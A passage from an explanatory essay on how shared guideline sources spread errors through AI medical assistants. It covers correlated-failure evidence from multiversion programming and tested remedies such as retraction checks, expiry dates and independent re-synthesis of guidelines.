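wrong answers = answers affected per day × (days to detect + days to correct).

Suppose people ask five AI systems 100 medical questions, each of them 1,000 times a day, split evenly between the systems. A shared source that is wrong on two of the questions produces 2,000 wrong answers a day. If five separate sources are each wrong on five, they produce 5,000. A shared error can therefore last two and a half times as long before it does more damage, as in this example:

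| | One shared source | Five separate sources |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers per day | 2,000 | 5,000 |
| Days to detect | 270 | 60 |
| Days to correct | 30 | 60 |
| Total wrong answers | 600,000 | 600,000 |

Sharing a source slows error detection because no assistant contradicts another. It can speed correction because the operators need only one new text, instead of finding and repairing mistakes in five places. In the example, halving the time to detect errors in the shared source would prevent 270,000 wrong answers, while halving the time to correct them would prevent only 30,000. An operator who relies on a single source should therefore spend more effort on looking for errors than on publishing corrections faster.

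Correction can be slow, however. European cardiologists took a long time to downgrade beta-blockers after the misconduct became public. An operator who can suspend a recommendation or attach a warning to it can act within a day, instead of repeating the error until the publisher corrects it.

The estimate treats all wrong answers as equally harmful, even though a wrong dose of a dangerous drug deserves a faster response than an outdated recommendation about a routine test.

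### Separate authors can make the same mistakes

A second source helps only to the extent that its mistakes differ from those in the first. Software engineers once hoped to get this benefit by having several teams write the same program, running all the versions, and taking a majority vote on the output.

Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a missile defence program from the same specification, without collaborating. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million randomly generated inputs.

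The average version failed on only about 700 of the inputs. But at least two versions failed on each of 1,255 inputs, roughly ten times as many as independent errors would have produced. Programmers who had never discussed the problem had made mistakes on the same difficult parts of it.

Voting would still have helped. By their failure counts, a majority of three versions picked at random would have failed on about 37 inputs in a million, 19 times fewer than the average single version. If the errors had been independent, it would have failed on about one, so an engineer who assumed independence would have greatly overestimated the system's safety.

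The experiment covered one program, so these ratios don't apply to guidelines. But guideline panels have even more in common than the students did. Panels read the same trials, learn the same statistical methods and sometimes share members. AI agents can have this problem too. Lin and colleagues found that their paired agents missed some numbers without raising an alert.

An operator who wants a useful second source should therefore look for one that differs from the first in more than name. Its panel might have gone back to the original trials, used different rules for including them, or worked for an organisation that the first panel's leaders can't instruct.

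### Remedies and how far researchers have tested them

Researchers have tested parts of several remedies, but nobody appears to have shown that any of them reduces shared errors in a clinical assistant that doctors already use.

An assistant could keep several syntheses on a disputed question and tell the doctor when they disagree. In the nearest test, Lin and colleagues' system screened each full article twice and referred it to an expert when the two decisions differed. The expert reviewed 22 articles, and 21 of the resulting decisions matched those in the original British guidelines. Flagging disagreements can thus be a good way to direct an expert's limited time. But a busy doctor may instead pick whichever guideline supports the plan they already had, and that remains untested.

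A record of the trials behind each claim would let reviewers find every recommendation that depends on a discredited study. Cole and Francis did this by hand for the European beta-blocker guideline, and the VITALITY study did it for thousands of meta-analyses. Alu proposes a record of sources for AI systems, but the design remains untested. The main obstacle is the amount of work. Panels often cite a pooled result without listing its trials, so somebody has to extract the list and keep it current.

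Retraction checks take much less work. Retraction Watch maintains a public database of retractions, and reference managers such as Zotero already compare users' libraries with it. An operator could run the same check every night on each paper in a collection and, with good records, on each trial in a meta-analysis. Besançon and colleagues' search through more than 20,000 guidelines shows that the method works at scale.

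But such a check finds nothing until a journal acts. A journal retracted a paper on a trial of Amgen's drug Tavneos after the FDA had reported its findings (The Jerusalem Post, *FDA findings lead to medical journal paper retraction*). An operator who also followed regulators' announcements could have flagged the trial sooner. Software should warn about a retracted paper instead of silently deleting it, because a corrected version may exist, as with the long COVID trial.

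Expiry dates would make someone review old advice at fixed intervals. The right interval depends on the subject. If recommendations change at a constant rate and half have changed after a time *m*, then the share that has changed after a time *t* is

1 − 2^(−*t*/*m*).

To keep that share below 10%, an operator has to review the advice after about 0.15*m*. With the lifetimes that McFarlane and colleagues reported, that is every 51 days for drug advice in living guidelines and every nine months for ordinary NICE guidelines. Many of the changes in their study were minor, so longer intervals might be enough. The study measured how long advice lasted, not whether expiry dates prevent errors. Software that hides all expired advice will also answer fewer questions, so a visible "overdue for review" label would usually be more helpful.

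Showing the guideline's evidence grades in AI answers would tell doctors which advice is most likely to change, though it would not have exposed the faulty advice on beta-blockers. No one seems to have tested whether seeing the grades changes what doctors do with an AI answer.

The most ambitious remedy, checking a guideline separately against the primary studies, has also been tested most directly. With experts stepping in at set points, Lin and colleagues' system found 89% of the studies NICE had included, and its draft recommendations agreed with NICE's 92% of the time. Without the experts and cross-checks, it found 80% of NICE's studies, and about a third of the studies it included were irrelevant.

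The researchers also used the system to update a real guideline on artificial lenses for cataract surgery. Assessors rated the new version clinically acceptable in two-thirds of assessments, compared with 13% for the ten-year-old original. The new version did about as well as an update by experts alone.

These results show that such a check is feasible, but not that it finds mistakes. The 12 main tests used NICE's own conclusions as the correct answers, so if the system had corrected a NICE error, it would have been marked wrong. Each step also received NICE's own materials, so mistakes in one step couldn't affect the next. A more informative test would include guidelines with known errors and count how many the system finds. Rereading published papers also won't reliably expose a well-fabricated trial.

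Each question took an average of 162 minutes, including about 47 minutes of an expert's time. At that rate, a specialist who works 1,600 hours a year could check roughly 2,000 questions in a year. That could cover the questions doctors ask most, which operators already know from their logs, though not a whole medical library.
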